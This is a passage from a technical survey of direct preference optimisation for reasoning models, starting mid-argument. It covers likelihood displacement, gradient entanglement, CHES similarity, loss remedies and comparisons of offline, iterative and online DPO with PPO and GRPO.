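When the probability of A falls to 0.4 and that of B to 0.05, the probability of C rises to 0.55, although no label involves C. All three trained policies write 31 after "3×12=36" with probability 0.889, and this is all that the preference pair determines. The probability of writing 36 in the first place is 0.8, 0.45 or 0.09, depending on the policy. A and B share this step, so its probability cancels from the loss.

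The best policy for a right-or-wrong reward raises the probabilities of both A and C, so this fall does not follow from the derivation. A second comparison, of C with B, would link the probabilities of A and C in this example, but a real problem has far more possible solutions than labelled pairs.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the phenomenon likelihood displacement. It occurs when the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall during training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the egg problem, the classification depends on whether we judge the final answers or the steps. Moving probability to C raises the share of right answers to 95%, but the steps in C are false. If C had ended in a wrong number, accuracy would have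 fallen from 50% to 40% with the same loss of 0.376.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Nothing in the loss prevents a fall, but something must still cause it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculate what one small training step does to each solution. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Then

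$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the weight of the pair. Each solution's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

If the dot product of the two gradients is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen solution gains probability and the rejected one loses it. If it lies between the squared lengths, both solutions lose probability when the rejected gradient is longer and gain it when the chosen gradient is longer. For example, suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and their dot product is 1.2. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-0.2c$ and the rejected one by $-2.8c$, so both fall while the gap widens by $2.6c$. Yuan and colleagues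 often found that the rejected gradient was longer.

Two solutions to the same problem usually share numbers, notation and whole phrases. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues prove that the dot product grows as the two responses share more similar tokens, even though individual tokens can add little to it or reduce it.

An identical beginning makes the dot product large but does not by itself cause a fall. Let $s$ be the gradient of the shared beginning, and $a$ and $b$ the gradients of the chosen and rejected endings. The change in the chosen solution is then proportional to

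$$s\cdot(a-b)+a\cdot(a-b)$$

The squared length of $s$ has cancelled. The term with $s$ is a side effect on the shared text, and the other term is the effect on the chosen ending. If every position had its own parameters, the side effect would be zero and training would lead to the policy that leaves C unchanged. In a neural network, the parameters that separate 31 from 30 also help to produce all the earlier tokens. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen ending rises by 1, but that of each of 400 shared tokens falls by 0.01. The log-probability of the chosen solution then falls by 3 overall. The rejected solution has the same drop of 4 on the shared text, so this drop does not change the gap between the two solutions and the DPO loss does not correct it.

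Reasoning pairs are vulnerable to this problem because a correct solution and an incorrect one may differ by only a few tokens in a long text. Pal and colleagues reported a related pattern in *Smaug* (2024). According to Yuan and colleagues, chosen responses lost probability in datasets where the two responses had a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one into the other.

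### Similarity inside the model

Razin and colleagues found that, on chat data, edit distance was a poor predictor of whether DPO would make the chosen responses less probable. They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by different measures of similarity and trained models with DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. In the subsets sorted by edit distance, the chosen responses became more probable in nearly every case, whether the two texts were close or far apart.

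A measure based on hidden states worked much better. With $H(y)$ for the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of response $y$, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2$$

Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Razin and colleagues derived the score from a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden state freely, and they replaced a set of varying coefficients with 1. The score still ranked the subsets correctly, which is useful evidence that these simplifications keep what matters for predicting the changes in probability, at least for chat.

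The score also depends on response length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states were positive. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, the score would be $|y_w|(|y_l|-|y_w|)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Most pairs in datasets that reward brevity have a longer rejected response.

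#### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues showed that a preferred response can become less probable even without long texts or large datasets, by training models on one prompt with single-token responses. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and made "Yes" more probable. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

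DPO can make correct solutions less probable because of the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. If training adjusts only the hidden state, it moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's row minus the rejected token's row. This also raises the score of every other token whose row points in that direction.

Suppose the rows have two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1), which means more agreement and less emphasis. A step in this direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.5, −1.75 and 0.5. The score of "No" falls less than that of "Never", while that of "Yes" rises. If the initial probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, both "No" and "Never" become less probable.

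The example shows why two nearly equivalent responses can make a bad pair. Their common features cancel in the difference, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the chosen response good. Razin and colleagues note that for longer responses, it is hard to describe in general which texts become more probable.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions first

Rafailov and colleagues offer a different explanation in their token-level paper. They argue that chosen responses should lose probability if developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on those responses, which is common practice. Their argument rests on an identity:

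$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The right-hand side is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. If the reference model writes exactly the kind of text found in the chosen responses, the average on the left is also the average implicit reward of those responses, so that reward must fall. In the summarisation experiment, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards of the chosen responses showed little trend and stayed above zero.

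The condition on the reference model is strict. Under the best policy in the egg problem, the average implicit reward over the reference model's solutions is −0.15, yet A and C both gain probability, because the average includes B. A more general version of the identity covers such cases. If $p_w$ is the distribution of chosen solutions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi)$$

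The chosen solutions can therefore gain at most $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on average, and fine-tuning on them uses up most of this room in advance.

When the reference model itself wrote the correct solutions, their log-probabilities have little room to rise, even without fine-tuning. For random samples that passed an answer check, the average rise is at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. With $p=0.7$, this limit is only 0.36, while log-probabilities can fall without limit. A gap of 3 in implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ requires the log-ratios of the correct and wrong solutions to differ by 30, so on average nearly all of the difference has to come from wrong solutions losing probability. Individual training examples can gain more than the limit, but only at the expense of other correct solutions.

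This asymmetry makes it easy for the preferred solution's probability to fall, but Razin and colleagues also observed this likelihood displacement in base models without initial fine-tuning. The explanations are mostly compatible. Gradient entanglement describes the mechanism in a single training step, CHES uses hidden states to estimate which preference pairs are prone to displacement, and the identities limit the possible outcomes of training.

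### When a fall costs accuracy

A worked solution of several hundred tokens is one of a huge number of ways to write the same argument. If training moves probability from the chosen wording to another, the log-probability of the chosen text falls but accuracy stays the same. Lowering the probability of a chosen solution can even be optimal. In the earlier example with a judge who reads the steps, C is better than B, but the best policy lowers C's probability from 0.20 to 0.12 because A is better than both.

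The fall in the probability of the chosen solutions is more worrying when the developer wants the model to write those solutions. Yuan and colleagues mention solutions written by people or by a stronger model, including those for mathematics and coding problems.

The clearest measured harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so those pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The closest equivalent in reasoning is a pair of correct solutions in which one is preferred for being shorter or clearer.

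Prior fine-tuning and pairs built around a single mistake are two supposed risk factors, but together they did not lower accuracy in a study of legal reasoning. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on chosen answers to yes-or-no legal questions, then ran ordinary DPO. For each pair, a stronger model wrote an argument with a specified error and then a corrected version. In every setting of the ablation, the models were more accurate after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. The paper does not report log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether the chosen answers became less probable.

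### Two additions to the loss

Pal and colleagues proposed a loss called DPO-Positive. According to Yuan and colleagues, it behaves like DPO as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, and adds a penalty when it is less probable. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the two responses and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, a loss of this kind is

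$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

In the egg example with $\lambda=5$, the policy that raises A to 0.711 still has a loss of 0.376, but the loss rises to 0.586 for the policy with A at 0.4 and to 3.82 for the one with A at 0.08. Training therefore favours the policy that raises A.

The other common remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution, also called the negative log-likelihood:

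$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. In terms of gradients, the chosen solution gains probability when

$$g_w\cdot g_l<\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta\,\omega\,|y_w|}\right)\|g_w\|^2$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of the pair in the DPO gradient. For a 200-token solution with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor in brackets is 1.1 at the start of training, when $\omega=0.5$, and about 2 once the gap in implicit reward reaches 3. The added term is thus weak at first and grows in relative strength as DPO's own gradient fades. With the gradients from the earlier example, whose dot product was 1.2, the chosen solution would keep losing probability until $\omega$ fell below 0.25.

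### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known test of the added term on reasoning is *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 2 70B Chat in rounds. Each round builds pairs in the usual way, by sampling solutions from the current model and checking their answers. The model is trained on these pairs using DPO plus the added term, with its version from the start of the round as the reference model. The trained model then generates the solutions for the next round.

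For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions from the model for each of about 7,500 problems and formed 10 pairs per problem, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones so that hard problems also had a chosen solution. In the last two rounds, they sampled with more randomness to try to get enough wrong answers. They used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. They ran similar experiments on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives percentage accuracy with one answer per problem.

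| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

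With majority voting over 32 samples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.7% for the original model to 88.7% after the fourth round. The later rounds did more than add data, since doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%.

The ablation compares the first round with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Leaving out the added term lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO did not make up for the missing term. DPO after fine-tuning left the model less accurate than fine-tuning alone, by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH.

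Pang and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO made the chosen solutions less probable, especially after fine-tuning, while DPO with the added term made them more probable. This fits the view that the fall does harm, but log-probability and accuracy did not always move together. Ordinary DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 6.2 points over the original model even as the chosen solutions became less probable. On MATH, it slightly raised their log-probability but did not improve accuracy.

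The added term may help simply because imitating correct solutions is useful. On GSM8K, fine-tuning alone improved on the original model by 9.6 points and DPO alone by 6.2, a total of 15.8, while the combined loss improved on it by 17.5. On ARC-Challenge, the separate gains of 2.0 and 5.0 add up to the combined loss's gain of 7.0. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite problem from DPO, since it made the rejected solutions more probable along with the chosen ones. Training with both losses at once kept the benefits of each, whereas DPO after fine-tuning undid some of what the model had learned.

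### Long reasoning traces

The solutions in those experiments were short by current standards. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write thousands of tokens before they answer, and used preference training to shorten their traces. The models were versions of Qwen with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 16 traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each of about 10,000 problems from MATH.

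One way of building pairs, reproduced from the Kimi 1.5 model, always chooses the shortest correct trace. The rejected trace is either a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or a longer wrong one. Another, called DAST, ranks traces using a token budget that depends on the problem's difficulty. The table shows the results for the larger model, with token counts averaged over correct answers.

| Pairs and loss | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens on MATH-500 |
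|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| Shortest chosen, DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| Shortest chosen, DPO with the added term | 55.8 | 92.8 | 2,373 |
| DAST pairs, SimPO | 53.8 | 91.8 | 3,264 |
| DAST pairs, DPO with the added term | 58.3 | 92.8 | 2,572 |

Ordinary DPO on the shortest traces made the model more concise but less accurate. The added term restored accuracy and made the traces shorter still. The differences are modest, about one of the 30 AIME problems and 10 of the 500 MATH problems, although Pan and colleagues averaged over 16 runs. DPO on the shortest traces reduced accuracy more on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unlike the training data, from 31.3% to 17.0%. The smaller model's accuracy, by contrast, fell by less than a point on AIME 2024, stayed the same on LiveCodeBench and rose by about two points on each of two other competition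 sets.

Pan and colleagues also followed 1,000 pairs during training. Under DPO, both traces lost probability in 75.4% of pairs and both gained it in 21.2%. The chosen trace rose and the rejected one fell in only 3.4%. SimPO did somewhat better, with both traces moving in the same direction in 85.6% of pairs. The added term improved DPO's accuracy in the experiment, but they do not give these shares for DPO with the term, so the results do not directly confirm that it helps by preventing the fall in probability.

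They attribute the fall partly to a small edit distance between the traces. This is doubtful for pairs of two correct traces, because one trace is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, so the edit distance is at least a third of the longer trace's length. The difference in length is a more natural explanation. A rejected trace that is much longer than the chosen one tends to have a high CHES score, and often a larger gradient because its gradient sums over more tokens. Both make a fall more likely.

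Choosing short traces does not itself seem to be the problem. Pan and colleagues' method, ChainPrune, merges steps with the same meaning across several traces into a tree, looks for a correct path with few tokens and steps, and trains with DPO plus the added term. Choosing the shortest correct trace gave 93.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,170 tokens. The fifth-shortest gave 92.0% with 2,376 tokens, and the tenth-shortest gave 92.6% with 2,427. On the three other benchmarks tested, the shortest choice also did about as well as the others or better.

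### What the remedies change in the derivation

DPO-Positive does not conflict with the optimum when the reward depends only on whether a solution is correct. The best policy makes every correct solution more probable, so the penalty on the chosen ones is zero. It does conflict when labels are noisy. If labellers sometimes prefer B to A, the optimum still requires B to become less probable, but the penalty discourages this in every pair where B is the chosen solution. While the penalty is active, the loss multiplies the chosen solution's log-ratio by $1+\lambda$, so the gap that training fits is no longer an estimate of the difference in rewards.

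The log-likelihood term keeps raising the probability of the chosen texts even after they exceed their reference probabilities. This does little harm when those texts are random samples from the model itself. In random pairs of egg solutions, the term favours A and C in a ratio of 5 to 2, which DPO's optimum also preserves. Selecting pairs breaks this agreement. If the developer always chooses the shortest trace, the term concentrates probability on short traces, which is the aim in ChainPrune but would be a distortion if only correctness mattered. Dividing by length also gives a 100-token solution twice the coefficient of a 200-token one.

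The term also trains the model to imitate every chosen solution, including one that is merely the better of two bad ones. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is necessary when another model wrote the pairs. LegalDrill suggests that it is sometimes unnecessary in that case.

Razin and colleagues prefer removing the risky pairs to changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term did. The derivation of DPO still applies to the remaining pairs, but they may no longer contain enough comparisons to determine the reward. Razin and colleagues did not test filtering on reasoning data, where it could also discard pairs that differ in a single wrong step, which show most precisely where a solution failed.

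Yuan and colleagues suggest changing the update, either by masking some tokens or by normalising the two gradients. If each gradient is divided by its own norm, the chosen solution in the earlier example gains $0.4c$ instead of losing $0.2c$, and the rejected one loses $0.8c$. To a first approximation, a step on a single pair can then never lower the chosen solution's probability or raise the rejected one's. But the normalised update is no longer the gradient of the DPO loss, so the derivation does not determine which policy it leads to.

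## Fresh samples, repeated rounds and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Many of the experiments described so far trained on pairs collected before DPO began. The model changes during training but the pairs don't, so they may contain solutions that the model no longer generates. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new solutions, and developers can do the same with DPO. A fair comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning therefore has to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the loss.

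### Why a fixed set of pairs goes stale

The derivation of DPO leaves open who wrote the solutions in a pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this for a finite set of responses and shows that DPO has a single optimum for each way of sampling them, although in general no explicit formula gives it. If a developer draws both responses in a pair independently, choosing response $j$ with probability $\mu_j$, the optimum satisfies this condition for every response $i$:

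$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\big[P_{ij}-\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\big]=0$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which $i$ beats $j$. Each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents in the data, must equal its actual win rate. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, all the brackets can be zero at once, and the sampling distribution does not affect the optimum. Otherwise, the optimum depends on which opponents appear most often. With labels from an answer checker, no finite rewards are optimal.

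A limited number of pairs also leaves most possible solutions unconstrained. The egg model that had drifted towards nonsense gave right answers 7% of the time and otherwise wrote the nonsense text D. The reference model writes D once in a million attempts, so pairs sampled from it would almost never include D. But a developer who samples 16 new solutions from the drifted model has a 69% chance of getting at least one right answer to pair with D. Training on that pair then lowers the probability of D.

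In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue that DPO can go wrong in more ways than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their reference model writes two responses with probability 0.5 each and never writes a third. The only preference pair favours the first response over the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, whereas the KL penalty in reinforcement learning would rule out the third response.

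This conclusion depends on the reference probability being exactly zero, and language models don't assign zero probability to a response. Suppose the third response had a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta$ were 0.1. If a reward model rated it just 1.5 higher than the first response, reinforcement learning would reach the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The preference pair doesn't prevent this error, but an answer checker does, because it grades the third response once the policy starts producing it. Checking new samples during training gives DPO the same protection.

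### Offline, iterative and online DPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the versions of DPO by a single number $s$, which is how many updates the policy makes before the model that generates the samples catches up with it. Training on problems with checkable answers works as follows:

1. Copy the policy's current parameters to the generator.
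2. Have the generator write several solutions to each problem in a batch, and check the answers.
3. For each problem, pick one correct and one incorrect solution at random. Skip the problem if all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss. Return to step 1 after $s$ updates, and to step 2 before then.

Offline DPO copies the parameters once, before training, so it can generate all its pairs in advance. Online DPO copies them after every update. Iterative DPO, which Pang and colleagues used with an added likelihood term, usually trains on a whole dataset before generating new solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues call their intermediate settings, with $s$ between 5 and 100, semi-online. A larger $s$ makes it easier to generate solutions in parallel.

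Developers must also decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. Suppose the labels in the egg problem follow a Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 1 and 0, and each round reaches the exact optimum with $\beta=0.5$. With a fixed reference model, the probability of B is 0.055 after every round. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the probability falls to 0.055, then 0.008, then 0.001. As with self-labelling, three such rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by 3. Updating the reference therefore changes the objective, even if the new samples contain no new information.

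Li and colleagues reset the reference model in each round of LegalDrill, but a stronger model, rather than the student, wrote the preference pairs. To target the student's weaknesses, they had another model diagnose its current mistakes and turn them into instructions for writing flawed arguments. They kept only pairs for which the student's confidence in the flawed answer minus its confidence in the corrected one exceeded a threshold.

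Another choice is which problems to use in each round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) split 790,000 problems into parts and used about 160,000 per round, because using them all in one round made it harder to limit how far the policy shifted. With a smaller set of 300,000, it used every problem in every round until the gains became insignificant.

Repeated rounds usually bring diminishing returns. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, the fourth round added only half a point. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports a similar plateau for STaR, which fine-tunes a model only on its own correct solutions. Average accuracy for three Qwen2.5 models on medical and mathematics questions was 62.5% at the start and 64.3%, 65.1% and 64.8% after successive rounds. For DPO, one likely cause is a shortage of useful pairs, since problems the model has learned to solve reliably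 no longer yield any.

### Early comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues compared iterative DPO with PPO on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The PPO reward was 10 if a program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and labelled them using the same tests. The table shows the percentage of introductory and competition problems that CodeLlama models solved in at least one of five attempts.

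| Model | Fine-tuned model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 9.1 |

Iterative DPO made all three models worse, although the tests gave nearly perfect labels. On CodeContests, a harder collection, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. The model had 1,000 attempts per problem and could submit ten of them after screening on the public tests. Offline DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced the score to zero, and the model produced many meaningless code fragments.

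PPO's lead depended heavily on tuning. With a basic set-up, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model to 44.4%. Without these changes, PPO would have done much worse than iterative DPO.

The pairs for iterative DPO were also only partly fresh. When none of the five sampled programs passed the tests, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen one. This happened on many problems, so training often contrasted a program from the dataset with one the model had written. The experiment shows that well-tuned PPO can succeed where DPO fails, but it does not show that the loss is the reason.

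### What GRPO and DPO have in common

Later work on reasoning often replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem and needs no value model. For a group with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the usual version gives solution $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update raises or lowers each solution's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Most implementations also have a KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits large changes, but the comparison with DPO is simplest without them.

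If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct, the update becomes

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct or the incorrect solutions. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this contrast from the GRPO objective, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses it to relate GRPO to DPO. With one correct and one incorrect solution, the update is

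$$\tfrac12\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

DPO's update on this pair contains the same bracket, multiplied by $\beta$ and by the pair's weight, so both methods move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update.

DPO and GRPO become even more alike if DPO draws two new solutions per problem and resets the reference model to the current policy before each update. Every pair then has a weight of 0.5, so the DPO update is $\beta$ times the GRPO update. But with a fixed reference model, the weight falls as training widens the gap in implicit reward, while GRPO's factor stays at 0.5.

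GRPO can keep this constant factor because it uses fresh samples. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, two samples include one correct and one incorrect solution with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over all possible groups of two, the update is exactly $\nabla_\theta p$, the gradient of the success rate. As the policy samples wrong solutions less often, the updates that lower their probability become rarer.

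With a fixed dataset, by contrast, a constant weight would lower the probability of the same rejected solution on every pass, however improbable it had become. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weight could make a language model degenerate. The two methods therefore no longer resemble each other when the pairs are old. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) proposes regularising the updates and controlling the mix of data when training on samples from other policies. In DPO, the comparison with the reference model is a form of regularisation.

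#### Are two samples enough?

GRPO usually uses groups larger than two because it is assumed to need many samples to estimate the mean and standard deviation reliably. The link with DPO led Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) to test groups of two in *It Takes Two*. They report performance on par with groups of 16, with one-eighth of the samples and over 70% less training time.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained less steadily with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result, because noisy updates can average out over a training run.

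Small groups are wasteful only if the developer doesn't use the saved samples on more problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of two solutions has a 4% chance of containing both a correct and an incorrect one, compared with 28% for a group of 16. But eight groups of two use the same number of samples as one group of 16 and produce an average of 0.31 such groups, compared with 0.28 for the group of 16.

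Group size also affects how much weight each problem gets. In a very large group, the update approaches $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta p$ is then five times as large for a problem solved 1% of the time as for one solved half of the time. With groups of two, the factor is the same for both problems.

Groups of two lose information when rewards are graded. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into advantages of 1 and −1, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 have the same effect as 1 and 0. Only the preference between the two solutions is used, as in DPO. In a larger group, a slightly worse solution and a much worse one can receive different advantages.

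### Separating fresh samples from the loss

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different versions of DPO and with GRPO, using the same answer checker and mathematics problems from the same dataset. After removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, they had about 261,000 problems. They used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for generating solutions. Their GRPO sampled from the current policy at every update and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 solutions per problem.

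| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Moving from offline to online DPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.0 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO changed it by only 0.6. The standard errors on this benchmark are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the results do not distinguish between the online and semi-online methods. Samples up to 100 updates old still gave most or all of the benefit.

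The results were similar for ordinary chat prompts, where a reward model supplied the preferences. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4% after offline DPO, 62.8% after online DPO and 59.1% after GRPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, GRPO scored higher than online DPO, 54.3 to 50.4.

Further experiments suggest that the form of the loss mattered little. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one worked about as well as picking one random pair. Combining the DPO and GRPO losses made no substantial difference, and neither did using more than eight solutions per group in GRPO. Adding the likelihood term that had helped Pang and colleagues brought no benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen solutions did not lose much probability in their runs, so the term had little to correct.

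Some of the gain from online training may come from updating the reference model rather than from fresh samples. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator, which also changes the objective. When they kept the reference fixed during online training on mathematics, response length was more likely to collapse, and performance fell with it. Comparing fresh and old samples under the same schedule of reference updates would separate the two effects.

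Online training also reduced the variety of the model's outputs on mathematics problems. The entropy of its next-token predictions fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO, and adding a reward for entropy did not reliably fix this. For offline DPO, the measured entropy stayed stable, but the measurement used old samples and could have missed a similar fall in the trained policy. DPO training also diverged at times, which Lanchantin and colleagues made less frequent by changing an optimiser setting.

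The near-tie between online DPO and GRPO is consistent with the generation-verification explanation, because both methods learned from the same checker. The near-tie is harder to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' results on code, where iterative DPO made models worse. Those experiments used harder tasks, older models, less frequent sampling and some chosen solutions taken from the dataset, and any of these could explain the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so their result may not hold for much larger models or very long reasoning traces.

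#### How much computation iterative DPO needs

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether several rounds of DPO could replace reinforcement learning when computing resources are scarce. They report that DPO with answer checks, run on one GPU for two or three days (the paper gives both durations), reached accuracy similar to that of models trained with reinforcement learning.

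It also gives two different average scores, 48.8 and 46.9, for SimpleRL-Zero, one of the reinforcement learning models in the comparison. A lead of one or two points for either approach would therefore mean little. The low hardware requirement is the more useful finding, especially since Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 GPUs, though with a different model and more data.

### DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

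Developers can use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think models went through DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Olmo 3 developers tested whether the DPO stage was useful for their 7-billion-parameter Think model.

According to *Olmo 3*, DPO on the delta-learning pairs improved the model, while further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered performance on every evaluation task. The developers then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the fine-tuned model and the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave consistently better results.

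This is direct evidence for including DPO in that pipeline, although the two runs did not train on exactly the same problems, because the developers filtered the reinforcement learning data to suit what each starting model could already solve. The DPO model had also received more training in total, and the comparison does not show whether using the same amount of computation for more reinforcement learning would have worked as well.

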